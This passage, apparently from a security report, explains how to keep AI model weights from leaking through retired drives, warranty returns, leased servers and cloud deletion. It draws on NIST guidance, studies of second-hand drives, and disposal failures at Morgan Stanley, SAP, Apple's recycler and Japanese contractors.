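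A developer can close this gap by scanning every drive's serial number when the drive arrives, when a technician removes it, and when it reaches the site where it will be destroyed. Any serial number that appears in the second list but not in the third belongs to a missing drive. The comparison is useful only if someone makes it often enough that a missing drive might still be found.

### Which organizations the rules bind

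SP 800-88 is guidance, so private companies can choose whether to follow it. Its recommendations become mandatory mainly through SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security requirements, which US federal agencies must apply to their systems. Cloud companies that serve those agencies generally have to meet it too.

Control MP-6, "media sanitization", requires an organization to sanitize the media it specifies before disposal, release from its control, or release for reuse. The organization must name the techniques it will use, and their strength must match the sensitivity of the information.

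Several optional enhancements add to this:

- MP-6(1) requires the organization to review, approve, track, document and verify sanitization and disposal.
- MP-6(2) requires it to test its equipment and procedures at set intervals.
- MP-6(3) requires it to sanitize portable devices, without destroying them, before connecting them to a system in circumstances it defines.
- MP-6(7) requires dual authorization, so that nobody can sanitize the specified media alone.
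- MP-6(8) requires the ability to purge or wipe specified devices remotely.

NIST includes the first three in its baseline for high-impact systems but leaves dual authorization out of every baseline, so an organization has to choose to add it. Doing so seems worthwhile for model weights, at least for archive media and dead drives. Two qualified people are less likely than one to record the wrong serial number, and an employee who wanted to steal a drive by reporting it destroyed would need an accomplice. These benefits depend on the second person checking the work before signing.

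SP 800-171 extends a similar rule to contractors and other organizations outside the government that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information below the classified level. They must sanitize or destroy media containing it before disposal or reuse. A defense contractor that trains a model on such data might have to treat the weights as covered, but a company that trains a commercial model on its own data has no such duty under SP 800-171.

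### The 2025 guidance on AI data

The security agencies have addressed retired drives in AI systems in only a few lines. *AI Data Security*, which the NSA wrote with US, British, Australian and New Zealand partners and published in May 2025, lists secure data deletion as the ninth of ten recommended practices. It advises organizations to erase any functional drive used for "AI data storage and processing" before repurposing or decommissioning it, using a secure method such as cryptographic erase, block erase or overwriting. For details, it refers readers to SP 800-88, which was then still in its 2014 edition.

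The recommendation does not mention weights. The guidance covers the data used to train and operate AI systems, mainly the supply of that data, deliberate tampering with it and gradual changes in it. But a drive used to store and process training data will often contain checkpoints as well. Erasing the whole drive removes both, so an organization that follows the advice also protects any weights stored there.

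A larger gap is that the recommendation covers only "functional" drives and gives no method for a drive that has failed. It also lists overwriting alongside the other methods without a warning about flash. This is partly because NSA addressed the guidance especially to defense and national security organizations that use AI in their daily work, many of which have no frontier weights to lose.

### A failed drive with a checkpoint on it

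Suppose a 15 TB flash drive in a training server stops responding. It holds two full checkpoints of a model the size of the largest Llama 3, about 11 TB in all, and it is still under warranty.

The developer first classifies the data. Nobody can read the drive, so the developer follows the rule in Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft and assumes that it holds data as sensitive as the system it came from. That system was a server that trained a frontier model, so the drive is classified as high-sensitivity.

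Nobody in the company will reuse a dead drive, which is already a reason to destroy it. However, the manufacturer wants it back in a warranty exchange and may repair it. The exchange would take the drive outside the developer's control, and the final text also advises destroying media that hold highly sensitive data rather than letting them leave. The developer should therefore give up the replacement unless its contract lets it keep failed drives.

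Staff can't clear the drive or send it a purge command. Degaussing won't affect the flash memory, and coarse shredding could leave chips intact. That leaves incineration, melting, or disintegration into very fine particles, and few data centers can do any of these on site.

If the developer encrypted the checkpoints with a key from a separate service, it can destroy that key within minutes, provided no copy of the key survives and no other data depends on it. The drive then holds only ciphertext while it waits to be incinerated. If the checkpoints were not encrypted, or if the key is stored on the drive itself, the developer has to guard the drive until it is incinerated. Staff should lock it up, log each handover and send an employee to watch the incineration.

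Verification has to begin before destruction, because the serial number can't be read after the drive is burned. Two people compare the number on the drive with the record of its removal from the server, and at least one of them watches it go into the furnace. They then inspect the residue and record the method, place, date and their names. If they also destroyed the drive's encryption key, they record that separately, since an auditor may want to know whether the drive was readable on the way to the furnace.

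This is a lot of work for one drive, and at the Backblaze failure rate, a developer with 10,000 drives would have to do it three or four times a week. It would be better to collect dead drives in a locked cage and destroy them in batches, but the cage then becomes a valuable target, especially if the drives are unencrypted.

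## Second-hand drive studies and failures in the disposal chain

Locked storage protects retired drives only until an organization hands them to a contractor. For more than 20 years, researchers have bought used storage devices to see what data earlier owners left on them. Regulators' orders, court papers and press reports show how several large organizations lost control of their retired devices.

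### What researchers found on used devices

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did the best-known study of second-hand drives. Over two years they bought 158 used hard disks for $5 to $30 each (Pope, 2003, *'Sanitized' hard drives prove data trove*). The disks came from eBay, computer stores and salvage companies (Roberts, 2003, *MIT*). They held more than 5,000 credit card numbers, along with medical records and detailed company accounts. MIT News reported that earlier owners had properly sanitized only 12 of the disks.

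*Concerned but Ineffective* (Ceci, Khan and colleagues, 2021) summarizes several later studies, including one by the data recovery firm Ontrack and the erasure firm Blancco. Digital Health's *Patient records found on drive sold on eBay* covers another, from the University of Glamorgan in Wales. The table also includes the 100 disks that Secure Data Recovery bought.

| Year | Researchers and sample | Where they got the devices | What they counted | Share |
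|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Garfinkel and Shelat, 158 hard disks | eBay, computer stores, salvage companies | Disks that nobody had properly sanitized | 92% |
| 2000s | University of Glamorgan, 133 hard disks, of which 75 worked | Britain | Data found with techniques open to anyone | 62% of working disks, about 35% of all |
| 2018 | University of Hertfordshire, 100 memory cards | Second-hand purchases | Personal data | 67% |
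| 2019 | Jones and colleagues, 100 phones | eBay | Earlier owners' data, found by forensic analysis | 19% |
| 2019 | Ontrack and Blancco, 159 devices | US, Britain, Germany, Finland | Sensitive data | 42% (15% had data that identified a person) |
| 2020s | Secure Data Recovery, 100 hard disks | Random purchases online | Recoverable files | 35% of all, 51% of those it seriously examined |

### Why the rates differ so much

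The rates vary partly because the studies count disks differently. Glamorgan's 62 percent leaves out disks that didn't work, while Secure Data Recovery's 35 percent includes 31 disks that it made no serious attempt to read. When all disks are counted, Glamorgan's rate falls to about 35 percent, close to Secure Data Recovery's. When the unread disks are left out of both studies, Secure Data Recovery's rate rises to 51 percent, 11 points below Glamorgan's.

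The studies also measure different things. Ontrack and Blancco found sensitive data on 42 percent of their devices but personally identifying data on only 15 percent. Ceci and colleagues write in their introduction that 91 percent of Garfinkel and Shelat's disks contained sensitive data, but they later explain that 9 percent of the disks were properly sanitized and that most of the others had recoverable data. A disk that nobody overwrote may hold no sensitive data, so 91 percent is better read as an upper limit on the share of disks that did.

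The type of device matters too. Phones have a reset function, which on iPhones destroys the encryption keys, but the owner of a memory card has to find an erasing tool. This probably explains much of the gap between 19 percent for phones and 67 percent for memory cards. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since a random sample of 100 devices would usually land within about 10 points of the true rate.

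Used devices on sale also don't represent all the devices that people stop using. Ceci and colleagues surveyed 131 people, most of whom had kept at least one old device. Of the 95 who answered about a kept device, 33 had kept it mainly because of privacy concerns. The devices on sale therefore come disproportionately from owners who worry less about privacy. Some sellers also wrongly think they have erased their data securely. In follow-up interviews with 35 of the respondents, about a third said they had deleted some or all of their files by hand and thought this was secure.

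Several of the sponsors stand to gain from alarm about leftover data, since Blancco sells erasure and Ontrack and Secure Data Recovery sell recovery. But the highest rates in the table come from universities, so the sponsors' interests don't obviously inflate the counts. Those interests are more likely to affect which number goes in the headline.

### What the samples show about data centers

None of these studies gives a failure rate for data centers. Most of the sellers seem to have been individuals or small firms, although Glamorgan's team also found company records. A data center that destroys all its drives never appears in such a sample, because none of them reach the market.

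Data centers also fail differently from households. Households decide separately what to do with their old disks, and some erase them properly. A data center sends a thousand drives through one process, so nearly all of them are clean if the process works, and nearly all are readable if somebody skips the erasing step. The average share of readable drives in the second-hand market therefore doesn't describe either outcome.

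Morgan Stanley lost about 1,000 hard drives in one project, more than all the devices in the table combined. Years later, the bank got 14 of them back from a buyer, and 13 still held customer data.

### Morgan Stanley's two data centers

In 2016 Morgan Stanley's wealth management arm took its two main data centers out of service. The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm. Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied the findings:

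1. Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to remove the equipment and have the data destroyed. The mover had no experience of destroying data. It had bid jointly with a disposal company that did, called IT Corp A in the order, but Morgan Stanley formally approved only the mover.
2. The mover collected about 4,900 devices, many of which held no data, and about 8,000 backup tapes. The devices included 53 disk arrays with about 1,000 hard drives in total.
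3. For a brief period the mover took devices to IT Corp A, which wiped or destroyed them and logged each one in a database that Morgan Stanley could read.
4. The mover then dropped IT Corp A and began selling devices to another company, IT Corp B, which understood that someone had already wiped them. Morgan Stanley had never vetted IT Corp B and did not know about it.
5. IT Corp B supplied papers confirming only that it had taken possession of the devices and the risk of loss. The mover emailed these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, and nobody there reviewed them.
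6. IT Corp B sold the drives on, and some reached an online auction site.
7. In October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma told Morgan Stanley that drives bought at auction gave access to its data.

The disposal chain failed when the mover handed the drives to IT Corp B, and Morgan Stanley paid the mover for wiping that nobody did. After the handoff, the paperwork carried an unfamiliar company's letterhead and didn't mention wiping, and the database entries stopped. Anyone who checked either record could have seen the problem. An accountant could also have caught it by following up on the resale proceeds. The contract entitled Morgan Stanley to 60 to 70 percent of them, but the SEC found no sign that it ever asked for the money.

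Morgan Stanley knew of problems with the mover's records by March 2017, but in a vendor review that May it lowered its rating of the risk from "Moderate" to "Low".

The arrays used striping, so a person needed most of an array's drives, in the right order, to read the data. Morgan Stanley's policy therefore advised against moving several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The mover nevertheless took the arrays away with their drives in place, an average of 19 per array, and IT Corp B resold them that way. Striping would not protect model weights if a buyer got a whole array that held the complete model.

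The tapes may have been incinerated, but Morgan Stanley's only confirmation is an email from IT Corp B. Morgan Stanley asked in January 2018 what had happened to the tapes, and IT Corp B replied that it had sent them for incineration in June 2016. It added that the lot number in Morgan Stanley's question wasn't the one it used.

Separately, in 2019 Morgan Stanley retired about 500 devices from its branch offices that kept fragments of recently opened documents. Checks of the firm's records eventually showed that 42 branch devices were missing. The devices could encrypt their contents, but the firm didn't turn encryption on until 2018, and a software flaw meant that even then it covered only new or overwritten data. Some of the missing equipment later turned up, according to S&P Global.

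In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US banking regulator, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million in a case that began with its *Consent Order* (2020). The reasons included the banks' failure to assess the risk of subcontracting and to keep a proper inventory of customer data. The SEC added $35 million in 2022, and a settlement with customers cost another $60 million. The SEC's case rested on rules that protect customers' records, so mishandling a drive that held only model weights would not have violated them.

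### Drives stolen or resold by Japanese contractors

Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo, leased its servers from Fujitsu Lease. In spring 2019, Fujitsu Lease removed the hard drives and gave them to a recycling company for disposal, according to Monolith Law's *Trends in Personal Information Leaks and Loss Incidents in 2019*. Fujitsu Lease handed over about 500 drives, according to a diagram in *HDD・SSD等のデータ消去の課題とフォレンジック*, Uehara's 2021 talk on the difficulty of erasing drives. An employee of the recycling company, Broadlink, took 18 of them home and sold them in online auctions.

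The Japan Times (2019) reported that a man who had bought nine of the drives contacted Kanagawa Prefecture. The prefecture eventually got all 18 unencrypted drives back, according to StorageNewsletter's *Kanagawa Prefectural Government Retrieves All Unencrypted Disk Drives Lost in Auction*. Someone could still have copied the data before the drives were returned, and copying leaves no mark on a drive.

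Broadlink told reporters that the employee had joined in 2016 and had since offered more than 3,900 storage devices and similar items for sale online, according to Jiji Press's *HDD Theft Suspect Posted 3,900 Devices for Sale* (2019). The company had searched employees' bags only at irregular intervals, and it had not yet worked out which other customers were affected.

This disposal chain failed inside the contractor's building, after the drives arrived and before anyone destroyed them. A bag search at every exit would probably have stopped the employee. The prefecture could also have sent someone to check that the drives were still there before destruction, but the check would have had to be thorough. If 18 of 500 drives are gone, an inspector who asks to see 20 at random has about a 53 percent chance of noticing that any are missing. With 100 drives, the chance is about 98 percent. Scanning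 every serial number is simpler than sampling, and encrypting the drives from the start is simpler still.

In a similar case, two hospitals in Hokkaido, Japan, hired a local waste company to destroy their drives, but 33 of the drives entered the second-hand market instead. Xinhua's *Improper disposal of hard drives triggers massive data breach linked to Hokkaido* (2026) reports that the drives held personal information on about 187,000 people and that up to 510,000 may be affected. A buyer at an online auction alerted the authorities in June 2025. The organization that runs the hospitals has filed a criminal complaint against the waste company.

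In 2026, Tokushima Prefecture could not show whether data had leaked from two missing external drives that held about 460,000 personal records. The drives disappeared after work passed to a subcontractor that the prefecture had not approved. Investigators found no sign of theft. MLex's *Japan's Tokushima says drives with 460,000 personal data records likely destroyed* (2026) reports the prefecture's conclusion that someone had probably destroyed the drives before erasing them. If so, the loss was harmless, but a complete record would have established what happened to the drives.

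### SAP's missing flash drives

In November 2022, four solid-state drives (SSDs) disappeared from a data center in Walldorf, Germany, owned by the software company SAP. One turned up on eBay, where an SAP employee bought it and confirmed its origin. It held personal records of more than 100 SAP employees, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Lost SSD from SAP data center found on eBay*. The other three were still missing when the article came out in mid-2023.

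Someone had moved the drives from a supposedly secure SAP data center to an unsecured building on the same site, where a thief took them. Nobody physically checked people as they left the data center. It was reportedly the fifth time in two years that disks had gone missing from SAP's European data centers.

These details deserve some caution. DatacenterDynamics and Malwarebytes' *Company finds lost SSD—and confidential data—for sale on eBay* (2023) both relied on reporting by The Register, a technology news site, so they are not independent. SAP declined to comment on its investigation. It said it had no evidence that anyone had taken confidential customer data or personally identifiable information on the disks, but this is hard to reconcile with the employee records.

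If the reporting is right, the failure happened before any outside company was involved. A contract with a disposal firm, however strict, would not have covered the move between buildings. A log naming the person responsible for each drive would have recorded who had them last, and drives that were still readable should never have gone to the unsecured building. This case is also the closest of these to an AI developer's situation, since a single flash drive from a compute server can hold an entire model.

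### Apple and the recycler GEEP

Apple hired the recycler GEEP Canada in November 2014 to destroy used devices within 45 days of receiving them. Between January 2015 and December 2017, Apple sent GEEP almost 577,000 iPhones, iPads and watches and recorded each serial number. Apple later found that about 18 percent of them were active on mobile phone networks, according to *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm, claiming it stole nearly 100,000 products* (Schwartz, 2020).

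*The details on Apple's lawsuit against GEEP Canada* (Paben, 2020) describes the alleged method from court records. According to Apple, GEEP employees moved devices to parts of the plant that the cameras did not cover, labeled them as copper bearings, shipped them out and altered the books to account for the missing weight. GEEP then allegedly issued certificates of destruction for devices that had been resold.

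GEEP acknowledged the thefts but blamed three "rogue employees", whom it sued. Apple claimed that senior managers were involved. No court decided which account was correct. Apple's suit ended in January 2025 without an order for costs, according to MacTech's *Lawsuit battle between Apple and GEEP Canada mysteriously disappears* (2025). Apple had asked for the dismissal one day before the suit's fifth anniversary, when it would have lapsed through inactivity, as AppleInsider's *Apple mysteriously drops $23 million lawsuit against recycler accused of stealing iPhones* explains.

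The case is a good test of weighing as a control, which recyclers often use because it's easier than counting. Apple claimed that GEEP had confirmed a loss of at least 11,766 pounds of devices, or about 5,300 kg. That is about 53 grams for each of the 99,975 devices that Apple counted, less than half the weight of an iPhone of the period. Unless most of the stolen devices were watches or stripped phones, the weight records covered less than half of the theft, and serial numbers worked much better.

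But they did better only because a stolen phone registers with a network when its new owner switches it on. A hard disk or server drive sends no such signal to its former owner. An AI developer with a perfect list of serial numbers could prove which drives it had sent for destruction, but it couldn't tell if one of them was running in someone else's computer.

### How owners learned of their losses

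The owners in most of these cases learned of the leak by luck. Honest buyers contacted Morgan Stanley, Kanagawa and the Hokkaido authorities. SAP confirmed its leak because an employee came across the drive on eBay. Only Apple found its losses through an audit, after the thefts had been going on for years.

A buyer who finds patient records on a second-hand drive can immediately see what they are and whom to call. Model weights contain no names, so a buyer who doesn't recognize them will probably format the drive, and the developer won't learn that the weights were on it.

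### What a chain of custody has to record

An owner can use a chain of custody to detect a missing drive only if it can match its own records with the contractor's. The cases show several ways this matching can fail.

The list has to identify individual drives, not just the servers that contain them. In early 2017 Morgan Stanley sent 61 servers for destruction and received a certificate for 61 servers, although its rules required one that listed all 244 hard drives inside. It asked for a new certificate, but the serial numbers on that one did not match its own records because each drive carried more than one serial number and the two companies had recorded different ones. The contractor had already destroyed the drives, so Morgan Stanley needed information from the manufacturers to confirm that they were its own. The two companies in such an arrangement should agree on which number to scan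 before any drive leaves.

Time limits are useful because a missing drive is easiest to find in the first few days. Morgan Stanley's policy for backup tapes required a contractor to destroy them within 24 hours, check a sample of the remains, and provide a certificate stating the method. The policy was sensible, but the SEC found that it was not followed for any of the 40,000 tapes the mover handled. GEEP's 45-day limit gave dishonest employees plenty of time to act, even when it was met.

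The contract should also require the owner's consent before a new company handles the drives. Morgan Stanley and Tokushima both lost track of drives after a contractor brought in a company that the owner had not approved. A contractor can ignore such a clause, so the owner also needs to track the drives itself, for instance by sending an employee to travel with them and watch their destruction.

Even careful handling loses some drives. If a drive changes hands five times on its way to the furnace, and each handover goes wrong one time in a thousand, about one drive in 200 is lost. A developer that retires 2,000 drives a year would lose about ten. Halving the number of handovers would still leave about five losses a year, which is a practical reason to sanitize each drive before it leaves the rack.

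### The resale market for data center drives

Morgan Stanley planned to have the equipment wiped and sold. The SEC criticized the firm for having no written policy on resale, which left employees confused about what was supposed to happen, but it did not object to resale itself.

Each broker or dealer who handles a used drive may assume that the previous one erased it. IT Corp B could destroy data, but nobody asked it to.

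Buyers can't always tell that a drive is used. In early 2025, customers in Germany and elsewhere discovered that shops had sold them used Seagate data center disks as new. Someone had reset the ordinary record of how long the disks had run. Anyone passing off a used disk as new has a reason to make it look empty, since old files would show that it was used, but a quick format is enough for that and can leave nearly all the contents in place. The discovery shows that large numbers of data center disks can pass through several dealers without a reliable record of where they came from, though it doesn't show that anyone's data leaked.

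Storage prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI companies bought up supply. The trade publication that carried Paben's article has since run the headline "Hardware demand puts new focus on parts harvesting". Higher prices will presumably lead some operators to keep their drives longer or reuse them internally, which delays disposal. But higher prices also give owners more reason to sell used drives instead of shredding them, dealers more reason to repair dead drives, and employees at disposal companies more reason to steal drives.

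For a frontier developer, the money from resale is trivial. Selling 2,000 used drives a year at $200 each would bring in $400,000, about half of one percent of what RAND's source estimated it cost to train GPT-4. But $200 may be more than a day's wages for the person who shreds the drives. None of the thieves in these cases is known to have wanted the data, and a developer that plans only for spies could overlook an employee who steals a working drive to sell it.

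## Servers and parts returned to vendors and lessors

A developer that never uses a disposal contractor still sends hardware to vendors for warranty repairs and returns leased equipment to lessors at the end of the term.

### How a warranty return works

NVIDIA sells complete AI servers under the name DGX. Under its *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), NVIDIA ships the replacement for a failed part by the next business day after it approves the return, possibly before the customer has sent anything back. If the customer doesn't hand the failed part to a carrier within ten days of delivery, NVIDIA bills them for the replacement at list price. NVIDIA decides whether to replace one part or the whole server. It may use refurbished parts for repairs, so a part that one customer returns could later go to another.

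The customer is responsible for removing its data before a return, but the technician replacing a drive may never have read the contract. NVIDIA's *E1.S NVMe Data Drive Replacement* lists eight steps for replacing a failed data drive in a DGX B300 server. The last step is to return the old drive in the packaging provided, and no step is to erase it. An erasure step would be useful because some drives that are faulty enough to replace still respond to commands.

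The drive in NVIDIA's example has a capacity of 3.84 TB, enough for four copies of the largest Llama 3 model's weights, which take up 810 GB. It may contain only part of one copy, however, because the server combines its drives into a single volume. If that volume stripes files across eight drives, each drive contains about 101 GB of the weights.

The server maker HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise) has a stricter rule. According to HPE's *Data Privacy & Media Handling*, company policy prohibits customers from returning storage media that contain sensitive data. They must sanitize or encrypt the media first, or keep them and pay an extra charge. If a drive fails with unencrypted weights on it, the customer has to keep it and pay the charge.

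A warranty doesn't force a developer to return a failed drive, because the developer can usually keep it and pay for the replacement. If a replacement costs $3,000, a developer with 10,000 drives and 173 failures a year would pay about $519,000 a year to keep every failed drive, which a frontier developer can easily afford. The greater danger is that a technician returns a failed drive out of habit.

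### Contracts for keeping failed parts

Vendors also sell contracts that let customers keep failed parts at no further cost. Dell's *Keep Your Hard Drive Service*, a datasheet for the office-computer version of its contract, warns that people with advanced recovery tools can exploit even damaged drives. The warning is correct, though it also helps Dell sell the service. Customers have to buy the service before a drive fails.

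Dell's *Data Security is paramount* (2024) describes a similar service for servers and a broader one that also covers boot cards, motherboards and memory. But neither service covers the GPUs in PowerEdge servers or the boards that carry them, according to the terms in *Keep Your Hard Drive for Enterprise/Keep Your Components for Enterprise* (2023). Each server needs its own contract, so if a developer forgets to buy some of them, only part of its fleet is covered and its technicians have to know which part.

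Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) lets US federal customers keep defective GPUs instead of returning them. It is unclear whether a private developer can buy the same service. It allows one repair per server in each contract term, and a customer can keep at most 5 percent of its covered GPUs. Once the customer reaches that 5 percent, it has to return every other defective GPU. A large training cluster could reach the limit quickly. Meta blamed faulty GPUs for 148 of the stops in 54 days of training Llama 3, a rate of about 1,000 a year among 16,000 GPUs. If each stop had required one replacement, Meta would have passed 5 percent within ten months.

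If a customer with one of these contracts mistakenly sends Dell a part that it had the right to keep, the part becomes Dell's property, and Dell has no duty to return it or remove the data. The contracts also don't apply to parts that Dell recalls for safety reasons, so a developer might have to return a whole batch of drives that it had paid to keep.

NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) describes two services, one for flash drives and one for every component in the server. Both require an active support contract. The broader service now also covers network switches, according to NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services*. But many NVIDIA GPUs are in servers from other companies. Under the support packages in NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), a customer with a broken GPU has to arrange the replacement through the server's manufacturer, whose terms presumably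 determine whether the customer can keep the old GPU.

HPE's broader service covers memory, network cards, controllers, processors and system boards, but HPE does not list accelerators. The customer must tell the support agent before the replacement that it wants to keep the part, and must copy the details from the label for HPE. These steps are inconvenient, but they create a record of the failed part while someone still has it.

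None of the contracts that let customers keep parts includes data erasure. Dell and HPE leave customers to destroy the parts they keep, so a developer that buys such a contract still needs locked storage and a way to destroy the parts.

### Which parts keep data without power

To decide which parts need this treatment, a developer can ask the vendor for a statement of volatility, which lists the memory components in a machine and whether each keeps its contents without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server from 2021, lists dozens of them, including the controllers in the power supplies. The table gives the main entries from Dell's statement and adds parts that the statement omits.

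| Part | Keeps data without power? | What it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Data drives | Yes | Checkpoints and finished weights |
| Boot drives | Yes | The operating system, logs, crash files, sometimes encryption keys |
| Backup flash on the drive controller (8 GB) | Yes | Data that was on its way to the drives when the power failed |
| Flash for the management controller (8 GB) | Yes | Firmware, and usually settings and logs |
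| Security chip (128 bytes) | Yes | Encryption keys |
| Network cards with their own processors | Usually | Their own operating system, settings and passwords |
| Main memory (up to about 8 TB) | No | Weights in use |
| Accelerator memory | No, apart from small firmware chips | Weights in use |

The management controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair a server remotely. Dell's statement describes the controller's flash memory as closed to ordinary programs, and BCM's *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product*, which covers a motherboard, lists no user data in the equivalent chip, so weights are unlikely to be in either. But administrators' passwords and network settings can remain there, and these could help an attacker reach servers that are still running.

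The drive controller is a less obvious place for weights to remain. It holds up to 4 GB of data in a fast cache before writing it to the drives, and if the power fails, it copies the cache to its backup flash. If power fails during a checkpoint and a technician then removes the controller, up to 4 GB of the checkpoint could leave with it. That is enough for 2 billion weights, or about 0.5 percent of the largest Llama 3. This would be rare, because the controller normally writes the saved data to the drives when power returns.

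The security chip has the least storage capacity but could matter most, because in some servers it protects the key that unwraps the drives' data keys. Returning the motherboard alone is therefore harmless, but returning the whole server is not, because the encrypted drives go with the chip.

A statement of volatility can also mislead someone who reads it quickly. Dell's statement leaves out optional components, including the GPUs. Its entry for the boot card lists only 8 MB of flash and a tiny identification chip, but the boot drives that plug into the card can hold hundreds of gigabytes.

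### Why memory loses its contents

Main memory and accelerator memory are forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine has to refresh it many times a second. Once the power goes off, the bits fade.

Dell's statement describes this loss as immediate, which is nearly right. J. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed in *Lest We Remember* (2008) that ordinary memory modules keep their contents for seconds after losing power, and much longer if very cold. They wanted to obtain disk encryption keys from computers that were running or had just been switched off. Newer processors scramble data before storing it in memory, but Yitbarek and colleagues found in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017) that the scrambling they tested was too weak to prevent such attacks.

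These findings matter for a machine that someone seizes while it's running, but very little for a return. A module shipped three days after a technician unplugged the server has spent those days at room temperature without power. An employee who could chill a live server's memory in time would already have physical access to the drives that hold the weights. One exception is persistent memory, which fits the same slots as ordinary modules but keeps its data without power. Intel stopped developing its version in 2022, but older servers may still contain some.

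NVIDIA lists 640 GB of accelerator memory for its DGX H100 server, and weights may fill all of it while a model is running. Programs that share a running accelerator can sometimes read data that other programs left in its memory, but this requires power, which a returned GPU no longer has.

Some customers nevertheless pay to keep old GPUs. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018) includes a service for DGX-1 server owners who were upgrading to newer GPUs and needed to keep the old ones for security reasons. An organization that handles classified data may have to treat any part that once held it as sensitive, even if little or no data remains on the part. A commercial developer would do better to spend the money on keeping drives, since a failed accelerator is expensive and holds almost no data.

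### What buyers found in routers and car computers

In *Discarded, not destroyed* (2023), the security company ESET reported on 18 corporate routers it had bought second-hand. One was dead, and ESET counted a mirrored pair as one, which left 16. Nine of the 16 (56 percent) still had their full configuration. All nine held enough information to identify the former owner, along with login details for private network connections or scrambled administrator passwords. Eight held keys that routers use to authenticate each other, and two held customer data.

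With only 16 routers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent, even if ESET had picked them at random. ESET also sells security products and has an interest in alarming results. The routers were too small to hold a large model, but the data on them may be more useful to an attacker than a fragment of a model, because someone with working network credentials could try to copy the complete weights from a live system. A developer can limit the harm by changing every password and key that was stored on a retired device, even one it has already erased.

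Replaced car computers are a closer parallel to a warranty return. When Tesla repairs or upgrades a car, its technicians may replace the computer behind the touchscreen. In 2020 the news site InsideEVs reported that a security researcher known as Green had bought such computers on eBay and found earlier owners' home and work addresses, contacts, calendar entries and Wi-Fi passwords. The owners had left their cars with the manufacturer, and many probably never thought to erase the old computer. A data center customer can make the same mistake when the vendor's engineer replaces a part and takes the old one away.

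The nearest published case of someone recovering part of an AI system also involves Tesla hardware. In December 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin described gaining full access to the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance. They extracted code and user data, including a video that a previous owner had deleted. They could presumably have extracted the computer's trained networks too, but Tesla puts those networks in every car it sells, so anyone can get hardware containing them by buying a car. The case shows that a determined laboratory can get past the protection on a used AI computer, but it gives little indication of how often data center hardware leaves with weights on it.

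### Repair shops, leases and missing drives

Accelerators are valuable enough that independent companies repair them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced NVIDIA GPUs, which US rules barred NVIDIA from selling there, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. A bare GPU carries almost no risk, for the reasons above. The risk comes from sending in a complete server because of one bad GPU and leaving the drives in it. In most servers, the drives can be removed in minutes. However, boot drives may be deep inside the case, and NVIDIA treats its support as void if a customer opens the case of a DGX server.

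A part that fails in a leased server may belong to the lessor. If Dell still owns the server and the customer has paid for the retention service, ownership of the failed part passes to the customer when the replacement arrives. A developer that leases from a bank or another finance company would need a similar clause from that company. At the end of the lease, the simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the drives, pay for them, and return the servers without them. The developer has to negotiate this before signing the lease.

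When a developer returns leased servers with their drives, somebody has to count the drives. Suppose a developer returns 100 servers that should hold eight data drives each, and the lessor finds only 799 drives. The lessor's bill for the missing drive may be the first sign that anything is wrong. A technician may have kept a failed drive and never fitted the replacement, moved a good drive to another machine, or stolen one. If the developer can't tell which of these happened, it doesn't know what was on the missing drive.

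A full count of drives doesn't prove that none were taken, because someone could take a drive with weights on it and put a cheap spare in its place. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the swap, but every warranty replacement also changes a serial number. To tell the two apart, the developer has to record each replacement when it happens, including both serial numbers and the location of the old drive.

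Vendors' bills can reveal some missing drives that these records don't. If a technician reports a failed drive as returned but keeps it, NVIDIA will bill the customer for the replacement, and an accountant may ask why. But the customer meets its obligation by handing the drive to the carrier. If the parcel then disappears, NVIDIA has no contractual reason to send a bill, and the customer may not learn of the loss unless it checks that the drive arrived.

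## How cloud providers delete data and reassign hardware

A developer that rents cloud storage has no drives of its own to count or return. The provider owns the drives and gives freed space to other customers long before it retires the hardware. The developer therefore relies on the provider to prevent the next customer from reading its old data, and to erase the drives when it retires them.

### A deletion request, step by step

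Google Cloud described its process in detail in May 2024. Suppose a developer deletes the 810 GB of weights of a large model from Google's object storage:

1. An employee asks Google to delete one object, a bucket (the container that holds objects) or a whole project. Google aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours.
2. Google hides the data but may keep it for a while in case the request was a mistake. For a deleted project, this recovery period lasts up to 30 days.
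3. Google then treats the space as free and overwrites it as new data arrives. In object storage it also destroys the encryption keys, so the weights become unreadable before anything overwrites them. Deletion from live systems generally takes about two months.
4. The backups expire. These are snapshots, stored images of whole systems at one moment, which Google makes in daily, weekly and monthly cycles. The weights remain in the older snapshots until those expire, within six months of the request.
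5. The drive retires, perhaps years later, and Google erases or destroys it.

The second step now applies to single files too. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, every bucket has kept deleted objects for seven days by default since March 2024. Customers can turn this off or extend it to 90 days, as Google Cloud's *Soft Delete* describes. The feature protects against accidental and malicious deletion, but a thief who takes over an administrator's account could also use it to restore a model that its owner deleted days earlier.

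### Promises and audits

The other two large providers follow roughly the same sequence with different time limits. Microsoft keeps a former customer's data for 90 days after a subscription ends, then deletes it, including backups, within another 90 days. Amazon Web Services (AWS) isolates a closed account and lets the customer restore it within 90 days, according to its *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024). The report also states that in some cases AWS keeps content for up to 30 days after an agreement ends, so customers may need to check which limit applies.

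| | Google Cloud | AWS | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to change one's mind after closing a project or account | Up to 30 days | Up to 90 days | 90 days |
| Deletion from live systems | About two months | No figure in the 2024 report | Within 180 days of the end of the subscription |
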